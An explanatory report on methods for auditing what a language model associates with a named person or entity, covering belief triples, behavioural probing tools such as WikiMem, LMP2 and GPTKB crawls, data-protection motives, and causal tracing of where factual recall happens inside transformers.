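# Auditing what a language model believes about a named entity by reading its internals

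## What it means to list a model's beliefs about an entity

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. That text repeatedly mentions people, companies and places, and the weights come to hold associations between names and properties, such as a person's birthplace or employer, or a firm's reputation for fraud. An entity is a particular person, organisation, place or thing that a name refers to. An attribute is a property the model associates with that entity.

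Auditing a model's beliefs about an entity means finding out which attributes the model associates with it. One approach is behavioural querying, which means learning what a model holds from its outputs alone, whether generated text or the probabilities behind it. Another is to read the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the entity's name. Comparing these approaches requires some idea of what the internal numbers are and some standard for a good audit.

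### How a model gets from a name to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design step by step. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an unusual surname may take several. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, matching patterns in the vector and producing a new vector in response. Both blocks add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

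Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. For one token position, its value after layer *l* is

x(*l*) = x(*l* − 1) + attention output(*l*) + feed-forward output(*l*).

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. The main model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a two-token name produces 64 activations to examine.

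In the final step, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the last layer's activation at the last token by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add to one. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "Rome" become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

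*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate. Whatever a later layer uses about a person must therefore pass through an activation, which makes activations a sensible place to look. However, they hold only what the model has computed for the current text. A fact stored in the weights may not appear in them if the text does not call it up, so someone reading activations still has to choose what text to give the model.

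### Beliefs as triples

The usual way to list a model's beliefs about an entity is as a set of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model's beliefs about France are all the triples in the set with France as the subject. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents software that prompts a model for triples about one entity, then for triples about the entities that appear as objects, and so on. Some of the resulting triples are false. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna produced one that puts the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a San Francisco skyscraper, near its base, when they are at the top. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier extraction in which the entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham consists mostly of correct triples but includes an invented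 spouse.

Errors like these belong on the list if the model really holds them. "Belief" is used here to mean an attribute that a model holds, true or false, so an auditor who moves the wings back to the top is describing the building instead of the model. This usage leaves open whether models have beliefs in the philosophical sense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for that, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests them on activations.

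Counting triples also requires deciding when names refer to the same entity. In a run on California, Giordano and colleagues' software merged five names for the BART rail system into one entity and kept Adobe the company separate from adobe the building material. One of the researchers checked a sample of merges blind and judged 78% correct. Mistakes in these decisions can combine two people who share a name into one list, or split one person across two lists, before anyone checks whether the attributes are correct.

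A model can retrieve a fact when asked in one format and fail to when asked in another, so an audit that lists a triple as a belief needs to specify the kind of question for which the model holds it. A database stores a fact once, and every query draws on that copy. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether models work the same way by following 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. Every fact was put in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should also appear in any other format it had already learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, the fact did not appear when expected; for a model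 with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

### True, stated, decodable, used

Four questions about a triple are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the model outputs it, whether an auditor can decode it from the model's activations, and whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Generated text is sometimes poor evidence of what a model believes, because a model can output a triple that it did not hold beforehand. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models for everything they had on 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout produced triples about 91. Nobody had written about these entities, so the models could not have learned their attributes from training text and most likely made them up while answering.

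A model may also encode a correct answer that it does not generate even in many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

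Decoding an attribute does not settle whether the model uses it. A probe for nationality may succeed because the activation reflects the spelling of a surname, and the model may never use that information when answering questions about the person. A model can also use an attribute without saying so. For example, a model that ranks job applicants might mark down the graduates of one university and cite their experience as the reason. Freedman and Toni (2026) examined this kind of gap in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between two profiles with graded attributes, then compared the attribute that each model named as most important with its choices.

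### Coverage and precision

Two fractions measure how well an audit has done. Coverage is the share of the attributes a model holds about an entity that appear in the audit's report. Precision is the share of the attributes in the report that the model really holds.

Suppose researchers train ten attributes of an invented person into a model and confirm that it holds all ten. An audit then reports eight attributes, six of which are among the ten. Its coverage is 6/10, or 0.6, and its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Judging an audit requires both numbers. An audit that reports only one attribute and gets it right has perfect precision but a coverage of 0.1. If an audit lists every city on Earth as the person's birthplace, it is sure to include the right one, but its precision is near zero.

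Nobody has a complete list of what a real model believes about a real person. Giordano and colleagues call the triples they extract a lower bound on what a model holds, and that bound depends on the prompt. The open model Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. A common substitute is to score the output against the world. Giordano and Razniewski did this for 20 models, using Wikipedia articles and web pages as the reference, and no model reproduced more than 35% of the reference facts. That score doesn't separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but left out. The scoring also counts a faithfully reported false belief as an error, so it measures how well the output matches the world rather than the precision of an audit. The reference was also incomplete, since Giordano and Razniewski estimate that the 20 web documents they allowed per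 entity contained 41% of the information in a set of 200.

What belongs on the list can also be decided in more than one defensible way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model usually produces it in at least one of two prompts that contain the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their plain questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models they tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 test facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning before answering. The same audit findings would cover a noticeably smaller share of the encoded facts than of the known facts.

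Researchers make up for the missing list by writing one themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote short biographies from these attributes and trained models on them from scratch. Because the people do not exist, the models cannot have learned the answers from any other document. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, adds that no attribute can be inferred from another, so a correct answer reflects recall.

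Testing an audit on invented people can mislead, because a model can sometimes guess an attribute from the name alone. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) built personas whose six attributes, including country of origin, favourite food and favourite sport, fitted the sound of their names. A model that had never seen the biographies got the country right 36% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 2% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the personas, and to zero in a third version with fantasy names and fantasy attributes. A high audit score on the first version may therefore reflect only stereotypes about names.

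A model may also fail to hold an attribute in a usable form even when the attribute appears in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography and afterwards trained the model to answer questions about half of the people. Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even though the model could reproduce the biographies. When they mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start, accuracy on people whose questions the model had never seen rose to 86.6%. Varied rewordings of each biography also raised accuracy sharply. The list of ten in the example above is therefore reliable only if someone has checked that the model learned all ten, as Li and colleagues did for their fantasy personas. Any claim about how far a score on invented people carries over to a politician with thousands of varied documents about her is mostly an assumption.

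### Confirming, ranking and listing

Methods for auditing beliefs perform three different tasks, confirming, ranking and listing, and published accuracy on one is little evidence of accuracy on another. Confirming starts from a complete triple and checks whether the model makes that link, for example between a particular woman and a particular employer. Ranking starts from the entity, a relation and a set of candidates, and orders the candidates. Listing is the only task that answers the question "what does the model believe about X?", because it starts from the name alone and has to produce both the relations and the objects.

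The jobs differ in difficulty for the model as well as for the auditor. The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail to name the band that first played there. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern widely. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran in reverse. The gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, and nine of their 13 models then found the reverse questions easier. Elhelo and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry during training. When a model first retrieved a fact by generating the answer, it went on to retrieve that fact in other formats on schedule in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% when it first retrieved the fact by choosing or verifying an answer. These ranges exclude cases where the other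 format was true-or-false statements, for which both rates were higher. Picking out a right answer therefore seems to take less knowledge than producing one.

The 9% result of Gekhman and colleagues comes from ranking candidate answers, so it depends on who supplied them. In 64% of the questions, the models' own samples lacked the reference answer, and the researchers added it by hand. Their probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise a true answer, but an auditor who did not already have that answer would not have known to test it.

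A method for confirming beliefs can also list them if the relation has few enough candidates to test them all. "Married to" has about 8.2 billion, as Gekhman and colleagues point out. Errors pile up with far fewer candidates than that. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 possible employers, of whom the model links one to the person. The test will probably flag the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones, for a precision of roughly 2%. The auditor also has to think of each relation to test. If the model associates the person with a crime and nobody thought to test for crimes, the list will omit that association however accurate the test is.

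## Asking the model: what behavioural querying finds and misses

European data protection law gives people a practical reason to want a list of what a model associates with their name. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation for the personal data it processes about them and demand that the data be corrected or, in some circumstances, erased. Search engines handle erasure by removing a web address from the results for the person's name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month. A language model has no address to remove, and its weights do not record which document a fact came from. Methods for making a model forget a fact require somebody to specify the fact first.

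Regulators disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. In Staufer's account from mid-2025, the Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities held that a model's weights contain statistical relationships between tokens and no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the stricter view that organisations should assess whether someone could extract personal data from a model by means reasonably likely to be used. An audit that recovers a person's attributes therefore provides evidence in this dispute as well as helping that person.

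There is some public demand for such a service. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) showed 303 EU residents what OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about them. They considered only 4% of the outputs privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct the personal data they generate.

Asking a model for an overview of its knowledge reveals little. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, and it replied that it did not "know" any. But a database of triples extracted from GPT-4.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, has entries for 1.2 million people. Behavioural audits instead either test one attribute at a time or prompt the model for all its information on one entity at a time.

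### Scoring test sentences

In 2023, Kim and colleagues published ProPILE, an early tool that gave a model some of a person's details and checked whether it could supply a missing one. ProPILE covered email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, family relations and affiliations, and they tested it on a single model with 1.3 billion parameters. Staufer's WikiMem, a much broader framework, ranks true and false values for a property by the likelihood the model assigns them.

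The auditor starts by choosing a property. WikiMem offers 243 of them, taken from the public database Wikidata, ranging from occupation and spouse to blood type and "convicted of". Each property comes with a plain sentence, such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", and ten paraphrases of it. The auditor fills each sentence with the true value and then with 100 false ones borrowed from other people's entries, such as "nurse" or "carpenter". For every version, the auditor computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model finds the sentence more likely:

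NLL(*h*, *v*) = −Σ log p(*w*ₜ | all earlier tokens),

where *h* is the person, *v* is the value and the sum runs over the tokens *w*ₜ of the sentence.

Comparing these numbers directly would favour common values, since "actor" is a likelier word than "limnologist" whoever the sentence is about. Staufer therefore adds two corrections. One uses a generic subject, *h*₀, such as "this person". The other uses garbled versions of the name, *h*′, such as "Enaj Doe". The score is

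*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*′, *v*)].

Staufer sets α to 1. The generic terms then cancel, leaving the average NLL for the garbled names minus the NLL for the real one. The score therefore measures how much more likely the value becomes when the real name replaces a garbled one.

Suppose "nurse" has an NLL of 13.0 with Jane Doe's name and 13.5 with the garbled names, while "biologist" has 14.0 and 17.0. "Nurse" is likelier in Jane's sentence but scores only 0.5. "Biologist" scores 3.0 and ranks higher because the real name lowers its NLL more. If a true value ranks first among the candidates, WikiMem counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

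Staufer applied the method to 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one, using five basic properties and 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known people. The rate did not rise steadily with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored only 18.7% on the lesser-known group. However, when larger models ranked the true value first, they tended to do so by a wider margin. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorised none of the properties for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people.

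These rates depend heavily on how many wordings have to succeed. The figures above reflect how consistently a model ranks the true value first across all 11. If one success is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises above 80% on every property. Some of that rise is luck, since random guessing among 101 candidates would pick the true value at least once in 11 independent wordings about 10% of the time. But most of it probably comes from facts that the model ranks first in some wordings and not in others. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may suit data protection law better, because the legal question is whether someone could reasonably extract the data.

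WikiMem checks whether the value in Wikidata ranks first, so it does not distinguish a model that firmly links Jane Doe to the wrong employer from one that links her to none. An auditor could look at which false value ranked first, but this would reveal the model's false belief only if that belief was among the 100 candidates. A model may also rank a true value lower because it fits the sentence awkwardly.

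### When the interface returns only text

WikiMem needs the probability of every token in a sentence the auditor wrote. Commercial chat interfaces usually give probabilities only for text the model generates, and some give none. Staufer and Morehouse adapted the method for these systems in a browser tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), which covers 50 properties and has the model complete broken words.

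A user who wants to check the residence of Harry Potter enters "Hogwarts" as the true answer. The tool sends the model "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" with an instruction to output only the corrected last word. It repeats this with 20 random two-letter fragments in place of "Ho", and uses five wordings for each of the 21 fragments, which makes 105 queries for a property with one true value. It then ranks the answers by how often they appear and how probable they were. GPT-5, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A returned no probabilities, so for these models each answer counts as one vote. An answer does not count if the model also gives it for "this person". With votes, a completion that was nearly certain counts the same as one that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Staufer and Morehouse warn that the resulting scores are less reliable.

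The LMP2 study tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. It scored answers about the famous people with F1, which combines the share of reported values that are true with the share of true values found. A perfect score is 1. Grok-3 reached 0.54 and GPT-5 reached 0.47, while two of the small open models, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B, scored below 0.2. LMP2 gives each result a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value. Confidence was generally higher for famous people than for invented ones, but high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Many models kept returning "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

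The design's accuracy is hard to interpret because some of the queries contain the first two letters of the right answer, and those letters may account for much of that accuracy. When Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random fragments from none to 50, the memorisation rate for famous people stayed between 53% and 54%, so the queries containing the true letters were nearly enough to produce the whole rate. The comparison with "this person" should offset some of this help, because that sentence ends in the same letters. Even so, LMP2 is better suited to people checking facts about themselves than to an auditor who does not know the answers.

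### Memorised facts and guesses from names

The 303 EU residents each chose three properties to test on GPT-4o and judged the results themselves. Overall, 45% of the model's top guesses were correct. The table gives Staufer and Morehouse's figures for eight of the properties.

| Property | Participants | Top guess correct | Said the information was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
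| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4o did best on properties with few possible values, or with values that a name suggests. It got two of 30 occupations right, although 25 of those participants said their occupation was online. If the model had memorised much about these people as individuals, occupation should have been one of its better results. The low scores for dates and heights are weaker evidence against memorisation, because LMP2 handles formatted values badly.

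Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 properties, but some of these have an answer that is right for almost everyone. Eight participants tested the model's answer for how many people they had killed, and seven judged it correct. In the test on famous and invented names, models returned zero for this property about 80% of the time.

Names influenced the results. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who thought it did not. Accuracy was no higher for rare names (45.6%) than for common ones (50.0%), even though a rare name should make it easier to connect a document with the right person.

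Some evidence also suggests that the model was doing more than guessing. Accuracy was 60.8% for information that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. Part of that gap comes from gender, which most people had online and the model nearly always got right. Staufer and Morehouse point out that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, where always answering "brown" would fail. However, every random fragment in LMP2 contains a vowel, so the letters "bl" would appear only for a participant whose answer began with them. This hint could explain at least part of that result.

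An auditor can change the name in a question to test whether a model has memorised a fact or inferred it from the name. Suppose a model says that a woman called Inês Carvalho speaks Portuguese. It will probably say the same of Marta Figueiredo, because both names suggest Portugal. If it also says that Inês was born on 14 March 1971 and works at a particular bank in Porto, but gives neither answer for Marta, it has most likely learned something tied to Inês's name. WikiMem's garbled names are a rough version of this control. Real names that suggest the same gender and origin would be a stricter one, because garbling can remove the cues that the auditor wants to hold constant.

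A correct answer is also stronger evidence of memorisation when it would be hard to guess. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83. A random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries, so the models must have learned these dates from text. The same argument doesn't work for gender or native language, which are much easier to guess. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that an output alone doesn't show whether a model memorised a record, inferred the answer, combined indirect clues or guessed from the general population. That is right for a single answer about a common trait, but controls and improbable facts can narrow the possibilities considerably.

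Whether an inferred attribute belongs in the audit depends on the audit's purpose. Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating a consistent output about a person as personal data whether or not it is true, since the model will keep attaching it to the name. By that standard, "speaks Portuguese" belongs on Inês's list. An auditor who wants to know what the model learned about Inês herself should mark it as an inference or leave it out.

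### Crawling: letting the model choose the properties

Test sentences can reveal only properties that somebody thought to include. Crawling avoids this limit by letting the model's answers determine which properties are recorded. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* used this approach to build GPTKB, a database of triples from GPT-4o-mini. The crawl began with a prompt for all facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then repeated the request for each named entity that the model identified in its own answers, such as MIT, to a depth of ten. A clean-up stage merged relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The final database contained 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities and took 27 hours and $3,500 to produce.

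To measure accuracy, the researchers had another model compare 1,000 of the triples with snippets from web searches. It classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. Later crawls used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawl that extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 and cost $14,000. Ghosh and colleagues found that 75% of a sample were true. For triples about people, 74% were true and 19% were false. Wrong triples were often close to the right answer. For example, one said that the future president William McKinley represented Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th.

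These percentages do not show how many of the false triples the model held and how many it made up to fill the list. Repeating the request can help separate the two. The GPTKB paper reports asking GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, 52 lists of about 21 triples each contained 79 different triples between them. A single run found about a quarter of what the group produced, although some of the 79 were paraphrases. A triple that recurs in most runs is a better candidate for a belief than one that appears once, but repetition is not proof, since the models in the LMP2 tests also repeated "ambidextrous".

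An auditor studying one person can afford to repeat the prompts, since the original crawl covered about 5.8 million names and its cost works out at less than a tenth of a cent per name. The auditor could also vary the prompt, which affects how much a model reports. GPTKB's prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as five or ten for obscure ones, and many of its entries have exactly 10 or exactly 50 triples. Giordano and Razniewski found that asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists raised its recall, the share of reference facts it reproduced, from 20.7% to 27.4% before the gain levelled off. Llama 4 Scout did better when the prompt first asked for relevant relations and then for the object of each one.

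### Refusals and silence

An empty list is not good evidence that a model has no beliefs about someone. Giordano and Razniewski compared ten kinds of entity, and people came out worst for all three models they tested. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, all of whom had Wikipedia articles; in no other category did it return nothing more than 16 times. Giordano and Razniewski think it was deliberately abstaining, possibly as a result of safety training. (Models that developers have trained to hide particular facts pose a harder version of this problem.)

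The amount of reasoning before an answer can also change how much a model reports. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 entities blank at its low reasoning setting and 15 at its high setting, while its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. Precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%, so some of the extra triples were probably invented, but the model must have held many of the facts it omitted at the low setting. The overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little.

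Models also leave out attributes that they would supply if asked. Only about 22% of the people in the GPT-4.1 crawl have a stated gender, and Ghosh and colleagues found sexual orientation listed for just 4,594 of them, mainly activists and celebrities for whom it was relevant. They conclude that the database contains virtually no sensitive content. But in LMP2, the closely related GPT-4o produced a sexual orientation for ordinary people on request and was usually right. A crawl with few sensitive attributes therefore shows that the model does not state them unasked, but the model may still associate them with people.

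Some omissions depend on which entity the auditor asks about. In the GPT-4.1 crawl, only 16% of marriages appear in the entries of both spouses. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted the model for the missing spouse in 100 marriages listed in only one entry, it gave the right name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a wrong answer in the rest. An auditor looking for beliefs about a woman should therefore search the whole crawl for triples that have her as the object, because a marriage missing from her own entry may appear in her husband's.

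### People who share a name

Test sentences and simple crawls identify a person by name, which many people may share. In the GPT-4.1 crawl, Alexander Hamilton's wife in the musical *Hamilton* has an entry that describes the historical Eliza Hamilton instead of the character. Ghosh and colleagues counted more than 4,000 family triples in which a fictional character became a real person or the reverse. For a private individual, the likely error is that the list includes a better-known namesake's crimes or achievements.

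*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a crawl of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and tries to keep namesakes apart during construction. The system gives each entity a description and includes it in the prompt to specify, for example, which John Stewart the model should describe. When a name recurs, the system prompts the model to judge whether the new mention matches any of the most similar existing entities. Giordano and colleagues use the same procedure in their software. In their check, it correctly kept all five sampled pairs of identically named entities apart, an encouraging result from a very small test.

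Adding a description, as in "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", narrows down the person but also gives the model another cue to guess from. For example, a model may say that she speaks German because of the city. Staufer added up to four true facts about a person before the test sentence and found that memorisation rates fell in every model, contrary to earlier work on extracting private data. The auditor can measure how much the model guesses from the description by giving an invented name the same description, and can then discard any attribute that appears for both names.

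### Properties nobody asked about

The GPT-4o-mini crawl contains 24,000 triples about hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, neither of which had a matching property in Wikidata. WikiMem takes its properties from Wikidata, so it could not have tested for them. LMP2 has a shorter list of 50 properties, and people test those selectively. In a survey of 155 EU residents, phone numbers and medical conditions were among the properties that worried respondents most, but fewer than 3% of the 303 people who used LMP2 chose to test either one.

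The strongest behavioural audit would combine the two approaches. The auditor would crawl the model repeatedly with varied prompts to find candidate attributes, including unexpected ones, then use scored test sentences to check each attribute against false values and control names. The auditor would also add a standard set of sensitive properties, since models seldom mention them unprompted. For a commercial model, web search would have to be turned off, because an answer from a deployed system may come from a page it has just retrieved, as Staufer and colleagues note.

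Such an audit would still miss an attribute that the model does not mention unprompted and that is not on anyone's list of properties. For instance, a model might associate a local builder with a particular lawsuit but leave it out of every description of him, and mention the lawsuit only when a prompt names the other party.

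## Where facts about an entity sit and how they are recalled

A model might mention a builder's lawsuit only when a prompt names the other party. It may still associate him with the lawsuit every time it processes his name, in which case an auditor with a good enough method for reading the right activation would find the lawsuit without asking about it. But if the model makes the association only when the text brings up the case or the other party, the activations for his name alone won't contain the lawsuit.

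Research on factual recall traces single facts through a model to see which tokens and layers they pass through, mostly using short sentences that the model completes correctly.

### Tracing a fact with activation patching

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measuring how the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find the activations that carry a fact. The researcher needs a sentence that names an entity and stops just before the attribute, together with the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

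1. Run the model on the sentence, save every activation and record the probability of the right answer. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model again with random noise added to the initial vectors of the tokens in the entity's name. The model now has little information about which entity the sentence concerns, so the probability falls. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation from the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record the probability again.
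4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P(answer, clean run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(answer, corrupted run with one activation restored) − P(answer, corrupted run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" as an example. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after noise was added to the name, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose that restoring one activation at the last token of "Needle" raises the probability to 0.600. Its indirect effect is then 0.599, or 65% of the total. If restoring an activation at "city" raises the probability only to 0.011, its indirect effect is 0.010, or about 1%. Most of the information the model needs to answer "Seattle" would then be in the activation at the end of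 the name, with almost none in the one at "city".

A large indirect effect shows that restoring a single activation is enough to recover much of the answer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may need several activations together. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one feed-forward or attention block at a time, the effects were negligible, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. They also found that with noise a third as strong as usual, the total effect was so small that they could hardly distinguish the contributions of individual activations.

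### The pattern in GPT-2

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Activations in two places had large effects on this probability. One was the last token of the sentence in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the entity's name in the middle layers. Restoring that token's activation at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the gap between the two runs.

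At the end of the name, most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring their outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored an activation while holding the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change. This suggests that the lower layers identify the entity and the middle feed-forward blocks use this identification to look up facts about it. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence.

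The activations that mattered most were sometimes at an earlier token than the last one in the name. When GPT-2 XL named the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the decisive activations were at "Windows". Its answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame". An auditor who reads only the last token will sometimes miss the activation that matters. The Montesson example also suggests a way to tell recalled facts from guesses. If most of an effect comes from a title or first name that many people share, the model is probably inferring the attribute from that cue.

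### Three steps from name to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined how a fact gets from the name to the prediction. They studied GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 sentences each. They mostly switched off parts of the computation and observed what failed, whereas Meng and colleagues restored activations. They describe three steps, which the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" can illustrate.

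In the early layers, the model adds many attributes of the company to the vector at the last token of the name, "Music", mostly through the feed-forward blocks. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the output of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, the share of words decoded from the vector that were related to the entity fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention outputs reduced that share by less than 30%.

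Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position of the sentence. Geva and colleagues tested this step by preventing the final position from attending to words outside the name for several layers in a row, which reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.

In the middle and upper layers, the final position then attends to the name and extracts the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple". Blocking attention to the name at this stage cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The extraction happens mainly in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, each with its own weights. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary. Feed-forward blocks did the same for 31.3%.

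The extraction step does more than copy the attribute from the name's vector. When Geva and colleagues converted that vector into scores for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average. It ranked first in the output of the attention block that extracted it. An auditor who checks only the vector's top-scoring tokens would often miss an attribute that the model goes on to state.

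Some attributes may not be in the name's vector at all. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, an attention head's weights linked a token of the name to the answer. In these cases, the vector might only need to identify the entity, and the head could supply the attribute when the relation requires it.

### Early attention in Qwen and DeepSeek models

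GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and small by current standards. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both kinds of experiment on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The GPT and Llama models mostly fitted the earlier account. In the Qwen models, however, restoring the outputs of early attention blocks at the last token of the name also had a large effect. The DeepSeek reasoning models built from Qwen models showed the same pattern, but the one built from a Llama model did not.

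Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention, but their tests disagree. In one test, they restored an activation but kept a single attention or feed-forward block at its corrupted value, in the layer where that type of block had its most concentrated effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the indirect effect by 8% for attention and 84% for the feed-forward block. They argue that information can bypass a single attention layer, and they put more trust in a test that switched off five consecutive layers. In that test, switching off early attention sharply reduced the number of entity-related words they could decode from Qwen models.

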